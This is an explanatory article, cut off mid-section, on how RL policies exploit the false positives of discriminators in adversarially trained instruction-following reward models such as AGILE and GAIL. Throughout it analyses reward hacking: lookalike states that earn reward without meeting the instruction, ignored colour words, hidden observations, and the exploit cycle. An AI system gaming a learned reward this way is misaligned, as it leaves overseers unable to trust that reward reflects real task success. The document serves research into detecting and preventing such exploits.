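# How Policies Fool the Discriminator in Adversarially Trained Instruction-Following Reward Models

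## How a policy and an instruction-following reward model are trained against each other

An instruction-following reward model is a neural network that takes an instruction, such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks", and a state of some environment, and outputs a score for how likely the state is to satisfy the instruction. A second network, the policy, chooses an agent's actions and learns to reach states with high scores. In adversarial training, the two networks learn at the same time. The reward model, here called the discriminator, learns to give high scores to examples of completed instructions and low scores to the states that the policy reaches, while the policy learns to raise the scores of its own states. This avoids the need to write a program that recognises success, but the policy can earn reward in any state that the discriminator scores highly, including states that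 do not satisfy the instruction.

### Why learn the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines the policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return as the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return. Only the reward specifies the task. In a maze, for example, the designer might subtract 1 point for each step, so that the best policy is to take the shortest route.

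Few instructions in ordinary language are so easy to translate into a programmed reward. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, use the L-shape to show why. The L may lie anywhere on the grid and point in any direction, and the position of any blue blocks is irrelevant. A programmed reward has to accept every valid arrangement and reject all others, for every instruction the agent might receive, so the programmer ends up writing a full interpreter of the language. Bahdanau and colleagues count about 389 million distinct states that would satisfy at least one of the 36 instructions in a small block-building task.

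Language models can write reward code, but *CoRe* (2026) notes that such methods often need the environment's entire code, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. A pretrained model that takes images and text can also judge success directly, but as of January 2026, *RoboReward* (2026) found such models far worse at rewarding robot tasks than at comparable image or text tasks.

The alternative is to learn the reward from examples. A person who cannot define an L precisely enough for a computer can still supply pictures of finished Ls. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) pursued the same idea at the same time as Bahdanau and colleagues. In *From Language to Goals*, they argued that a reward learned from language transfers to new environments better than a policy learned from language.

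### Imitating an expert

The adversarial part of the scheme comes from imitation learning, where the agent has recordings of an expert instead of a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, usually under the abbreviation GAIL. The recordings consist of pairs of a state *s* and the action *a* that the expert took in it. A discriminator *D* learns to tell the expert's pairs from the policy's, and its output serves as the policy's reward. Ho and Ermon look for a balance point of

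$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]-\lambda H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

The first average is over the expert's pairs, and the second is over pairs from the policy π. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ sets its weight. Here *D* is high for the policy and low for the expert. Most modern implementations reverse this convention, as Santana notes, so *D* and 1 − *D* swap places in the formula. A high *D* then means that a pair looks like the expert's, and the policy gains by raising it.

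Training alternates between the two networks. Santana illustrates one round with invented scores. The discriminator gives an expert trajectory 0.9 and one of the policy's trajectories 0.3. The policy update changes the agent's behaviour until a new trajectory scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour and lowers that score to 0.5. Apart from the entropy term, the procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. One is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, and the other is how often the expert does. When the distance is zero, the policy behaves exactly like the expert and no discriminator can tell them apart.

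### A block world for instructions

Bahdanau and colleagues applied this idea to instructions in a framework called AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). They tested it in GridLU, a 5 × 5 grid surrounded by walls. Blocks come in three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and three colours (red, blue, green). The agent can move in four directions, pick up or drop a block, or do nothing. Both networks receive the whole grid as a 56 × 56 pixel image.

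Instructions in the main task, GridLU-Relations, describe spatial relations, for example "put a red circle above a blue square". The grammar from Bahdanau and colleagues allows 15 descriptions of a block: nine with both colour and shape, three with only colour, and three with only shape. Some instructions relate the agent itself to a block, in either order, through one of five relations (the four compass directions and "same location"), giving 5 × 15 × 2 = 150 instructions. The rest relate two blocks with different descriptions through one of the four directions, giving 4 × 15 × 14 = 840, for a total of 990.

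Even these instructions can be ambiguous. For example, a block in the top right corner could count as "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that every direction means the immediately neighbouring cell, and they wrote a checker that applies this rule. AGILE's networks have no access to the checker, which is used only to measure how well they have learned the rule. They must learn it from examples of goal states, which are states that satisfy the instruction they are paired with.

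Another task, GridLU-Arrangements, asks for shapes such as a line, a square or a "snake". The researchers deliberately wrote no checker for it and judged the results by eye.

### One iteration of AGILE

For the instruction "put a red circle above a blue square", the environment supplies a starting grid with those two blocks and a third, irrelevant one in random places, and the policy acts for 15 steps. A buffer stores each state the policy visits, paired with the instruction, and keeps the policy's 100,000 most recent pairs.

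Next comes the discriminator's update, on a batch of 256 pairs. Half are positive examples from a fixed dataset 𝒟, in which each instruction *c* comes with a goal state *g*. The other half come from the buffer ℬ and count as negative examples. No person or program inspects them first. The discriminator's weights then move so as to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}[-\log(1-D(c,s))]+\mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}[-\log D(c,g)],$$

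where *D*(*c*, *s*) is the estimated probability that state *s* satisfies instruction *c*. Suppose the policy has left the red circle two cells above the blue square, which breaks the adjacency rule, and the discriminator scores that state at 0.7. As a negative example the state adds −ln(0.3), or about 1.20, to the loss. At a score of 0.2 it would add only 0.22, so the update pushes the score down. A goal state from the dataset with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11, and there the update pushes gently upwards.

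The policy's reward at each step is

$$\hat r_t=[D(c,s_t)>0.5],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The misplaced circle, at 0.7, therefore pays exactly as much as a perfect arrangement at 0.99. Reward also arrives at every step and not just at the end. A policy that enters an accepted state at step 10 of a 30-step episode and stays there collects it 21 times. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

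$$R_\pi=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\hat r_t+\alpha H(\pi),$$

with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a small bonus, weighted by α = 0.01, for keeping the actions varied. Apart from the source of the reward, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the experiments, fifteen parallel processes trained the policy while another trained the discriminator, so the two networks did not take turns and each had to adapt as the other changed. Before each discriminator update, Bahdanau and colleagues also discarded the highest-scoring buffer pairs, because some of them were probably successes. The share they kept is the anticipated negative rate, ρ. At its best setting, the policy ended 99.5% of relation episodes in a goal state. This required a large dataset, since performance peaked at around 130,000 examples.

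### What changes from GAIL

AGILE departs from GAIL in three ways, and each affects what the policy can get away with.

Its discriminator takes an instruction as input, so one agent can learn hundreds of tasks. But the same grid may be right for one instruction and wrong for another, so the discriminator has to determine whether the grid matches the instruction.

The discriminator also evaluates states alone, whereas GAIL's evaluates pairs of states and actions. An earlier workshop paper by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, gives the practical reason for this. For many instructions, it is difficult or impossible to obtain expert trajectories for the agent to imitate, but AGILE needs only examples of the finished result. As a result, the discriminator has no information about how the agent reached a state.

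AGILE gives the policy a fixed reward when the discriminator's score is above 0.5 and none otherwise, whereas GAIL bases the reward on the logarithm of the score. Under AGILE, a state that barely passes the threshold therefore earns the full reward, and the policy gains nothing by making it more convincing. Other ways of converting the score into a reward change these incentives.

Later systems mix these choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) trains a language-conditioned reward and policy adversarially on Room-2-Room, a dataset of navigation instructions for photographed buildings. *CounterAlign* (2026) applies an instruction-conditioned discriminator to robot control, and the discriminator again receives both actions and observations.

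Much of the closest follow-up work uses the *BabyAI* gridworld (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018). The agent observes only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and follows instructions in a synthetic subset of English, across 19 levels of difficulty. The platform includes a programmed verifier that checks whether the agent has carried out an instruction, and a scripted bot that supplies demonstrations.

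The agent sees only part of its environment, so its last observation does not always show whether it followed an instruction such as "Pick up a box in front of you". In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) therefore gave their discriminator whole trajectories, including actions, and rewarded the policy only at the final step of an episode.

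### Two senses of fooling

Writers on adversarial imitation often describe a good policy as one that fools the discriminator, and in GAIL this is the purpose of training. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) explains that this involves following the teacher's trajectories as closely as possible. GAIL's objective measures success only by comparison with the expert's behaviour, so a policy that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert has met the objective. *TAD* (2026), which trains a student policy for robots against a discriminator of this kind, states explicitly that the resulting reward measures likeness to the teacher, not success at the task.

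Bahdanau and colleagues write Γ(*c*) for the set of all states that satisfy instruction *c*. The dataset holds only a sample of that set, often a small one. In GridLU-Arrangements, it held 100,000 states, less than 0.3% of the total. A state can therefore belong to Γ(*c*) without resembling any of the examples. The discriminator can also give a score above 0.5 to a state outside Γ(*c*). A policy that collects reward there has fooled the discriminator in the undesirable sense, because the instruction remains unfulfilled.

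The two senses of "fooling" the discriminator are easy to confuse because genuine successes and wrongly accepted states both increase the agent's reward. For GridLU-Arrangements, Bahdanau and colleagues kept the saved copy of the agent that "best fooled the discriminator", meaning the one that earned the most reward from it. They had to look at the final grids of 200 episodes to find out whether the policy had been producing genuine successes or wrongly accepted states.

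### Wrong verdicts and wrong labels

There are four cases, depending on whether a state satisfies the instruction and whether the discriminator classifies it as satisfying the instruction. The examples in the table again use the instruction "put a red circle above a blue square".

| | Discriminator accepts (reward 1) | Discriminator rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **State satisfies the instruction** | Correct acceptance: the circle is directly above the square, and the policy earns its reward | Wrong rejection: the circle is directly above the square, and the policy earns nothing |
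| **State does not satisfy the instruction** | False positive: the circle is two cells above the square, and the policy earns a reward anyway | Correct rejection: the circle is two cells above the square, and the policy earns nothing |

A false positive is a state that the discriminator accepts even though it does not satisfy the instruction. When the discriminator evaluates whole episodes, as in the work of Żołna and colleagues, the false positive is a trajectory. A false positive becomes an exploit once the policy has learned to produce it because of the reward.

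Many false positives are never exploited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on language models that learn from automatic answer checkers, finds that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach whatever triggers it. One checker flaw that rewarded "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. A flaw that fired only half the time went unexploited because it gave too small an advantage. These are text models, not agents facing a discriminator, but the need to reach the trigger applies to both. A GridLU discriminator might badly misjudge a grid with eight red circles, but this would not matter in the relations task, where episodes never contain more than three blocks.

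*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives, where the reward model accepts a failure, are more harmful to instruction-following agents than false negatives, where it rejects a success. An agent with only an exploration bonus, which is equivalent to having a reward model that rejects every success, did better than agents with the same bonus plus an instruction reward that sometimes rewarded failures. The reward models in that study did not learn alongside the policy, so the results don't show how much of the harm a discriminator could undo by continuing to train.

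Sorting states into the four cells requires a judge other than the discriminator. GridLU-Relations uses a programmed checker, but most realistic settings need human judges. *VLAW* (2026), a robotics project whose reward model is not adversarial, labelled 40 trajectories by hand and found that the model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting a trajectory only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 sharply reduced the number of false positives. A stricter threshold moves cases from the left column of the table to the right, and these can include genuine successes as well as failures.

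Training labels can be wrong independently of the discriminator's outputs, or verdicts. AGILE's basic scheme labels a state only by its source, positive if it comes from the dataset and negative if it comes from the buffer. When the policy does place the red circle directly above the blue square, that state enters the buffer and may be used as a negative example, which makes it a mislabelled success. If the discriminator scores it at 0.9, the verdict is right and the label is wrong. The state then adds about 2.30 to the loss, nearly twice as much as the misplaced circle did at 0.7, and the update lowers a score that should stay high. With the misplaced circle, the verdict is wrong but the label is correct, so training can correct the verdict.

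The literature uses "false negative" for both errors. Bahdanau and colleagues apply the term to successes that carry a negative label and, later in the same paper, to successes that the discriminator rejects. Żołna and colleagues use it only for the labels. The distinction matters because a genuine success and a false positive enter the buffer with the same negative label, and in the basic scheme only the fixed examples in the dataset can teach the discriminator to score them differently.

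## Where a trained discriminator can be wrong in the policy's favour

A discriminator trained on dataset and buffer examples learns how likely a state is to have come from the dataset rather than the buffer. It does not learn directly whether the state satisfies the instruction. Its ideal score can be calculated for any state that appears in training, but not for other states.

### The ideal score for a single instruction

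Fix one instruction. Let *p*(*s*) be the density of state *s* among the positive examples, meaning the share of them that are in that state, and let *q*(*s*) be its density in the buffer. Suppose that the discriminator can give each state any score, independently of all the others, and that the two kinds of example have equal weight, as in AGILE's batches. State *s* then contributes

$$-\,p(s)\log D(s)-q(s)\log\big(1-D(s)\big)$$

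to the loss. The derivative with respect to *D*(*s*) is −*p*/*D* + *q*/(1 − *D*), and setting it to zero gives

$$D^*(s)=\frac{p(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}.$$

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) derives the same ratio for generative adversarial networks (GANs), where an image generator takes the place of the policy. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives the ratio for adversarial imitation, and trains agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated playroom.

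*D*\* exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* is larger than *q*. An ideal AGILE discriminator would therefore reward states that are more common in the dataset than in the policy's recent experience. The meaning of the instruction affects the score only through the choice of positive examples.

| State | *p* | *q* | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state in the dataset that the policy has not visited | above 0 | 0 | 1 |
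| Goal state in the dataset that the policy has visited | above 0 | above 0 | *p*/(*p* + *q*) |
| Goal state missing from the dataset that the policy has visited | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Non-goal state that the policy has visited | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Any state in neither the dataset nor the buffer | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If the dataset contains no mistakes, an ideal discriminator never accepts a non-goal state that is in the buffer, so any errors it makes on visited states disadvantage the policy. The state in the table's last row, however, contributes nothing to the loss, so scores of 0.01 and 0.99 give the same loss. The tutorial avoids this case by assuming that both densities are above zero everywhere, and warns that points never visited in training otherwise have "undefined behavior". *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) likewise states the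 formula only for points that at least one of the two distributions can produce.

### Successes without reward

Suppose that 100 arrangements satisfy the instruction and that the positive examples are spread evenly over them, so each has a density of 0.01. The policy has learned to build five of these arrangements. Together they make up 40% of its buffer, or 0.08 each, and the other 60% consists of failures and states on the way to a goal. For each of the five,

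$$D^*=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.08}\approx 0.11.$$

All five are real successes, but they earn no reward under AGILE's threshold. The 95 goal arrangements that the policy has never built have an ideal score of 1.

A lookalike state, such as a red circle two cells above the blue square, is in neither the dataset nor the buffer, so the data do not fix its score. Because it resembles the goal states, the network might give it 0.7. The policy would then earn 1 per step in the lookalike and 0 in the successes it has mastered. It would gain by abandoning those successes for either the lookalike or a new goal arrangement, which earn the same reward. It adopts whichever it reaches first, and dropping a block one cell too early may be easier than building a different arrangement.

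The problem arises because the policy concentrates on a few goals. If it spread the same 40% over all 100 arrangements, each would have a density of 0.004 and an ideal score of 0.71, and every success would earn a reward. AGILE discards the highest-scoring buffer examples to try to reduce this penalty on success.

A trained discriminator can err in the policy's favour in three ways. It can extrapolate wrongly to states outside its data, ignore part of the instruction, or receive an observation that hides the relevant fact. These errors look alike, but further training affects them differently.

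### States outside the data

Almost every grid the discriminator scores is missing from its training data, so it must generalise from similar ones. Bahdanau and colleagues estimate that their relations task has at least 17 million combinations of instruction and starting grid. The buffer holds 100,000 pairs, which amount to about 3,300 episodes of 30 steps, or three to four episodes for each of the 990 instructions.

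*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that a smooth network may generalise beyond the data's support. This is often desirable, because it lets a discriminator accept an L-shape in a corner where no example had one. The same smoothness also raises the scores of near misses. Bahdanau and colleagues found it crucial to cap the size of the discriminator's weights, which limits how sharply the score can change between similar grids. A circle two cells above the square may therefore score close to a correct arrangement, since only the position of one block differs.

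The training data also don't determine where the discriminator should stop accepting states as successful. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent starts at the top left and the examples of success lie at the bottom right. Early in training, a standard classifier may place its boundary anywhere between the two. Common remedies such as weight decay smooth the boundary but can create misleading reward peaks. On one task, a classifier that kept training on the policy's states learned to reward states whose horizontal coordinates were close to those of the successes, and the agent got stuck.

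Their own method gives unvisited states a definite score. For each state, it fits the classifier once with the state labelled as a success and once with it labelled as a failure, and compares how well each fits. If every state has its own separate parameter, the resulting score is

$$\frac{G+1}{N+G+2},$$

where *G* counts the state's appearances among the positive examples and *N* counts the policy's visits. A state in neither set scores 1/2, then 1/3 after one visit and 1/10 after eight. Unfamiliar states thus earn a temporary bonus for exploration, which visits remove. With a neural network the formula no longer holds exactly, because visits to one state also change the scores of others.

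The risk of errors in the policy's favour is greatest when the reward model never trains on the policy's states. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) describe this problem in reward models trained on human-rated states. Because the ratings cover only part of the state space, the model can greatly overestimate the reward elsewhere, and training steers the policy toward those overestimates. They call these errors "reward delusions". Their remedy is a second network that estimates whether a state resembles the rated ones, and the policy receives the predicted reward only in states that do.

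Adversarial training has a different defence. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* that an agent can exploit a success classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward, so they retrain the classifier in every round with the policy's latest states as negative examples. Once the policy visits a wrongly accepted state, that state's *q* is above zero and its ideal score changes from undefined to 0.

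### Words the discriminator neglects

This defence assumes that the discriminator can give the wrong state a different score from the right one. Suppose the instruction is "put a red circle above a blue square", the grid also contains a green square, and the network has learned shapes and positions but ignores the colour of the square. It must give the same score to a red circle above the blue square as to one above the green square. The best it can do is base that score on how common the shared pattern is in one of its two sources of examples relative to the other.

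Every positive example contains the pattern. Suppose 40% of the states in the buffer do too, always with the green square. While the network ignores colour, its best score for the pattern is 1/(1 + 0.4), or about 0.71. This is above 0.5, so the policy earns full reward for the wrong square. At 90%, the score is still 0.53. It would fall to 0.5 only if every state in the buffer contained the pattern, which cannot happen because the buffer also holds the grids from the start of each episode. More negative examples therefore cannot remove the reward until the network learns to use colour.

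They do, however, increase how much the discriminator can reduce its loss by learning it. In this example, a network that ignores the colour has a loss of at least 0.84, while one that uses it could reach zero. If only 1% of the buffer were green-square failures, using the colour could reduce the loss by only 0.06. Ignoring a word therefore adds little to the discriminator's loss until the policy exploits the error, which then produces the examples that can correct it.

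Theory on generalisation in adversarial imitation describes the same problem. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, study a distance between expert and policy defined as the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in a given class 𝒟 can produce. If the class contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero, however badly the policy performs. For richer classes, they prove that, with high probability,

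$$V_{\text{expert}}-V_{\pi}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{policy error}+\text{sampling error}+\text{optimisation error}\big).$$

The left side is the gap in true return. The policy error is the distance that remains even for the best policy available, the sampling error comes from having finite data, and the optimisation error is how far training stops short. The factor ‖*r*‖ measures how much weight it takes to build the true reward *r* out of discriminators in the class. The theorem applies only if *r* can be built this way. Combining discriminators that ignore colour cannot give a reward that depends on colour, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

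A richer class makes ‖*r*‖ smaller but increases the sampling error, because it can also fit chance patterns in the data. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same trade-off for GAIL. In experiments on three simulated locomotion tasks, Xu and colleagues varied a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's score. A moderate penalty produced better policies than no penalty or a strong one. These results are for single tasks, and instructions add further distinctions that the class must express.

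Even a network with enough capacity may learn the wrong distinction. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* notes that images and language together allow "many undesirable classification boundaries", some of which rely on features irrelevant to the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) compares the result to a camera operator whose reward depends on telling cows from camels. If the background is the easier clue, the operator may film scenery with no animal in it.

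### Facts the observation hides

A discriminator that sees an observation *o* instead of the full state can learn only

$$D^*(o)=\frac{p(o)}{p(o)+q(o)}.$$

If a success and a failure produce the same observation, they get the same score, whatever the network's size and however long it trains.

Suppose an agent must put a toy inside a box, and from one camera angle a toy behind the box looks the same as a toy inside it. Images like this make up 10% of the positive examples. The policy has learned to put the toy behind the box, and these images make up 5% of its buffer. The ideal score is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so the failure earns reward. Once the policy has raised the share in its buffer to 20%, the score falls to 0.33 and the failure no longer earns reward. But neither does any real success seen from that angle, so training can replace wrong acceptances with wrong rejections but cannot remove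 both.

The remedy is to change the discriminator's input. In GridLU, the agent's marker changes colour when it carries a block, because Bahdanau and colleagues wanted the image to show the whole state. The simulated playroom has containers, furniture and L-shaped rooms that block the view, so its discriminator receives a short sequence of past observations instead of the state. The sequence helps if the deciding event was visible and recent enough to be included. The BabyAI discriminators that evaluate whole trajectories address the same problem.

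### The life of an exploit

In AGILE, an exploit caused by extrapolation should go through a cycle. Suppose the lookalike with the circle two cells above the square starts with a score of 0.7.

The cycle begins when the policy drops the circle there by chance and receives a reward. The bonus for varied actions makes this more likely, and reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour more frequent. Using their programmed checker, Bahdanau and colleagues measured false positives of 20–50%, depending on ρ, during the first 20 million of 500 million training steps. They suggest that these early errors may even have helped by giving the policy some reward before it could complete an instruction.

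The algorithm then adds the lookalike to the buffer as a negative example and trains the discriminator on it, which lowers its score. AGILE's filter can delay this correction because it may discard a high-scoring exploit as a probable success.

Once a state's score drops to 0.5, the policy stops receiving reward for it and has an incentive to seek other states. The measurements support this only in aggregate. At the best setting of ρ, the discriminator's accuracy rose to 99.5%, so most of the early false positives must have disappeared. Bahdanau and colleagues reported error rates over time but did not track individual states, so they did not observe a policy leaving a particular exploit because its score had fallen.

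After the policy moves away from the lookalike, new pairs replace the old ones in the buffer. Once another 100,000 have entered, no examples of the lookalike remain, and its ideal score is undefined again. The network's weights do not change at that moment, so the score stays low at first. But no training example now lowers it, while the positive examples keep raising the scores of similar grids. If the score drifts back above 0.5, the policy can rediscover the exploit. Keeping some older samples would guard against this.

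The return is a prediction from the algorithm, not an observation. When ρ was too large, false positives became more common later in training, which fits the prediction. But Bahdanau and colleagues attribute the discriminator's decline at these settings to mislabelled successes, and their error rates are not enough to separate the two causes.

### What an equilibrium guarantee leaves open

GAN theory appears to rule out exploits when the discriminator is optimal. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* reports that if the discriminator is optimal at every step, the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution. At that point *p* equals *q*, and the discriminator gives 0.5 to every sample from either distribution. A policy at this point would have no exploits because it would visit only states that occur among the positive examples.

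The most important condition is "optimal at every step", which means that the discriminator has fully corrected its score for every visited failure before the policy changes again. In AGILE, the policy keeps training while the discriminator is still correcting its scores, so an exploit can be rewarded until the correction is complete. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for success classifiers, which would eventually reach the correct solution but often give uninformative or incorrect rewards before then.

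The guarantee also needs a large enough network and enough data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that training can appear successful while the generated distribution remains far from the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a discriminator may find no difference either because there is none or because it is too weak to detect one. The colour-blind discriminator fails for the second reason. The book adds that proving an equilibrium exists does not prove that gradient methods will find it.

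The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives a small example of how adversarial training can fail to converge. One player adjusts a number *x* to make the product *xy* small, and the other adjusts *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the second player raises *y* because *x* is positive. Once *y* is positive, the first player lowers *x* until it is negative, and then the second player lowers *y*. With infinitesimally small steps, *x* and *y* circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance, and with larger steps they can spiral outwards. Each player responds correctly to the other's current position. In the same way, the discriminator is right to lower an exploit's score, and the policy is right, by its own objective, to abandon the exploit afterwards. According to the tutorial, there was no known theory that predicted whether GAN training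 would converge.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) prove in *C-GAIL* that the matched state, where the policy equals the expert and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, is not an equilibrium of GAIL's usual objective, even with unlimited data and network capacity. In that state the discriminator favours no action over another, but the objective's entropy term still favours more random actions than the expert's, so the policy drifts away from the expert. Without the entropy term the matched state is an equilibrium, but the policy explores less.

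Earlier proofs that the policy converges to the expert rely on strong assumptions. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019), for instance, assumes linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Luo and colleagues added a term that pulls the discriminator's output towards 0.5, which sped up learning and reduced the swings in performance on five simulated robot tasks. Those swings are evidence of unstable training, but they don't necessarily mean the policy is exploiting the discriminator, because its true return can also fall when the discriminator stops rewarding good behaviour.

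AGILE cannot reach the matched state because its positive examples are all goal states, while its buffer also includes the states on the way to them. A policy that reaches a goal at step 10 of a 30-step episode and stays there spends 70% of its steps in goal states. If it visited goals in the same proportions as the dataset, each would have an ideal score of 1/1.7, or 0.59, and would still earn a reward. But if it visited a goal more than about 1.4 times as often as in those proportions, that goal's score would fall below the threshold. Without the filter, a policy that succeeds by repeating a few solutions would lose its reward for them and have to search again for states that the discriminator accepts.

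## False-positive states that have been observed

Few published cases show a particular state fooling a discriminator that takes an instruction as input and keeps learning alongside the policy. Establishing such a case requires judging whether the state satisfies the instruction, knowing the discriminator's score for that state, and having evidence that the reward led the policy there. Studies of instruction-following agents usually report only how often the agent succeeds. The clearest descriptions of exploits come from studies of robots that learned a single task from a frozen reward model.

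### Failed arrangements without scores

GridLU-Arrangements meets both conditions but has no checker, so people had to judge the results. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the AGILE paper, describes the judging procedure.

The task has nine kinds of arrangement. Half the episodes begin with four square blocks of one colour, and the instruction names only the arrangement. The other half begin with four blocks of one colour and four of another, and the instruction also names the colour to use. The discriminator receives the instruction and an image of the whole grid.

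Bahdanau and colleagues started ten training runs with different random seeds and saved checkpoints of the agent over 100 million steps. They kept the run and checkpoint with the highest reward from the discriminator. That agent built the right shape in 58% of the 200 final grids they judged, succeeding in 92% of those with four blocks and 24% of those with eight. If the two kinds were equally common, as these figures imply, 76 of the 84 failures involved eight blocks.

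Their explanation is that the agent tended towards the right arrangement, but blocks of the other colour got in its way and it could not recover. This is plausible because an agent carrying a block in GridLU cannot enter an occupied cell, and eight blocks fill almost a third of the grid. On this account, the agent was pursuing a real goal state and got stuck in most of the failures, so those failures are not exploits. The 92% success rate also suggests that the discriminator had learned the shapes well enough to train the agent to build them.

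The eight-block episodes have more obstacles than the others, and they also add a colour word that the discriminator could ignore. If it did, it would reward a finished shape in the wrong colour or in a mixture of both colours. The agent's attempts at the right arrangement are evidence against this, but the success rates alone cannot distinguish this explanation from the effect of the extra obstacles.

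They also cannot show how many of the 84 failed grids were false positives. The discriminator may have accepted many of them, or it may have scored every one below 0.5, in which case the policy received no reward for ending there. Settling this would require comparing the discriminator's score for each grid with the human verdict. Even a high score would not prove exploitation, since an agent that gets stuck can end up in an accepted state by accident. If the policy reached such states more often as training went on, that would be evidence of exploitation.

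This gap matters more because the researchers chose the agent by modelled reward. If reward is otherwise equal, a run that succeeds in 60% of episodes and never earns reward for a failure would rank below one that succeeds in 50% and earns reward for failures in a further 15%, because the second run is rewarded in 65% of episodes. Each run also trains its own discriminator, so the highest reward may come from the most lenient discriminator rather than the most skilful policy. Choosing by modelled reward was reasonable without a checker, but it favours exploits wherever they exist.

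### Reward for waiting in the playroom

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* comes closer to naming a specific false-positive state. In a simulated playroom, a setter gives an instruction and a solver carries it out. The discriminator receives the instruction and a short sequence of the solver's images, and learns alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's behaviour from that of human solvers.

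In one episode that the researchers plotted, the setter asked for a white robot to be put on the bed. The discriminator's reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot down in the right place. The reward was also high at the start, while the solver was waiting for the instruction. They explain that the discriminator could not yet tell the agent from a person, because people wait at that point too.

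The reward in this system is −ln(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's score. If people and the agent spend equal time waiting for an instruction, an ideal discriminator would score waiting at 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 per step. A clumsy attempt at the task that scores 0.1 gets only 0.11 per step, so waiting can bring more reward than trying. Waiting is a doubtful false positive, though, because there is no instruction yet to violate. It is also hard to exploit, because the setter decides when to give the instruction, and once the instruction appears in the discriminator's input, standing still should no longer look human.

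The researchers then changed the robot's colour in the instruction (to red according to the text, to blue according to the figure's caption) and rescored the same episode. The solver's actions no longer matched the instruction, and the reward was much lower except during the initial wait, so the discriminator did take the colour word into account, at least in this episode.

Human raters also watched about 10,000 episodes of each agent and judged the best solver successful in 57% of them. The researchers note that its failures were often close to what the setter had asked for. As in GridLU-Arrangements, the success rate measures the agent's performance, not how the discriminator judged the failures. Individual ratings of human solver episodes matched the majority only about 88% of the time, partly because words such as "near" are open to interpretation. Some apparent false positives in such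 a task would therefore be disagreements about what the instruction means.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why a suspicious failure does not prove that the discriminator caused it. The instruction was to put a particular object on the bed. Judging by its scores, an agent trained only to copy human actions, without a discriminator, appeared to put objects on the bed at random. In an adversarially trained agent, the same behaviour would look like an exploit of a discriminator that ignored the object's name.

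DeepMind's later agents used a reward model that was not trained adversarially. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people watched recordings of agents and made over 5 million marks at moments of progress or regression. A language-conditioned reward model learned from these marks before the policy trained on its output. The modelled reward rose throughout training, and success in live tests with people also rose, to 89%, which was 93% of the human rate.

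If the agent had widely exploited the reward model, these two measures would normally have diverged. However, the agent also kept training to imitate human players, which would have discouraged it from reaching unusual states where the reward model was wrong. The researchers warn that such a model is useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's. In a tower-building test, they collected human judgements of the improved agent, used them to update the reward model, and then trained a new agent on the updated model.

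### A robot arm that blocked the camera

Xu and Denil describe three exploits in detail. Each reward model learned to predict a programmed reward from images of a single simulated task, and the policy then trained on those predictions. The images came from 50 recorded episodes for two of the tasks and 200 for the third, and covered every stage from random behaviour to expert performance. None of the three cases involved language or a co-trained discriminator.

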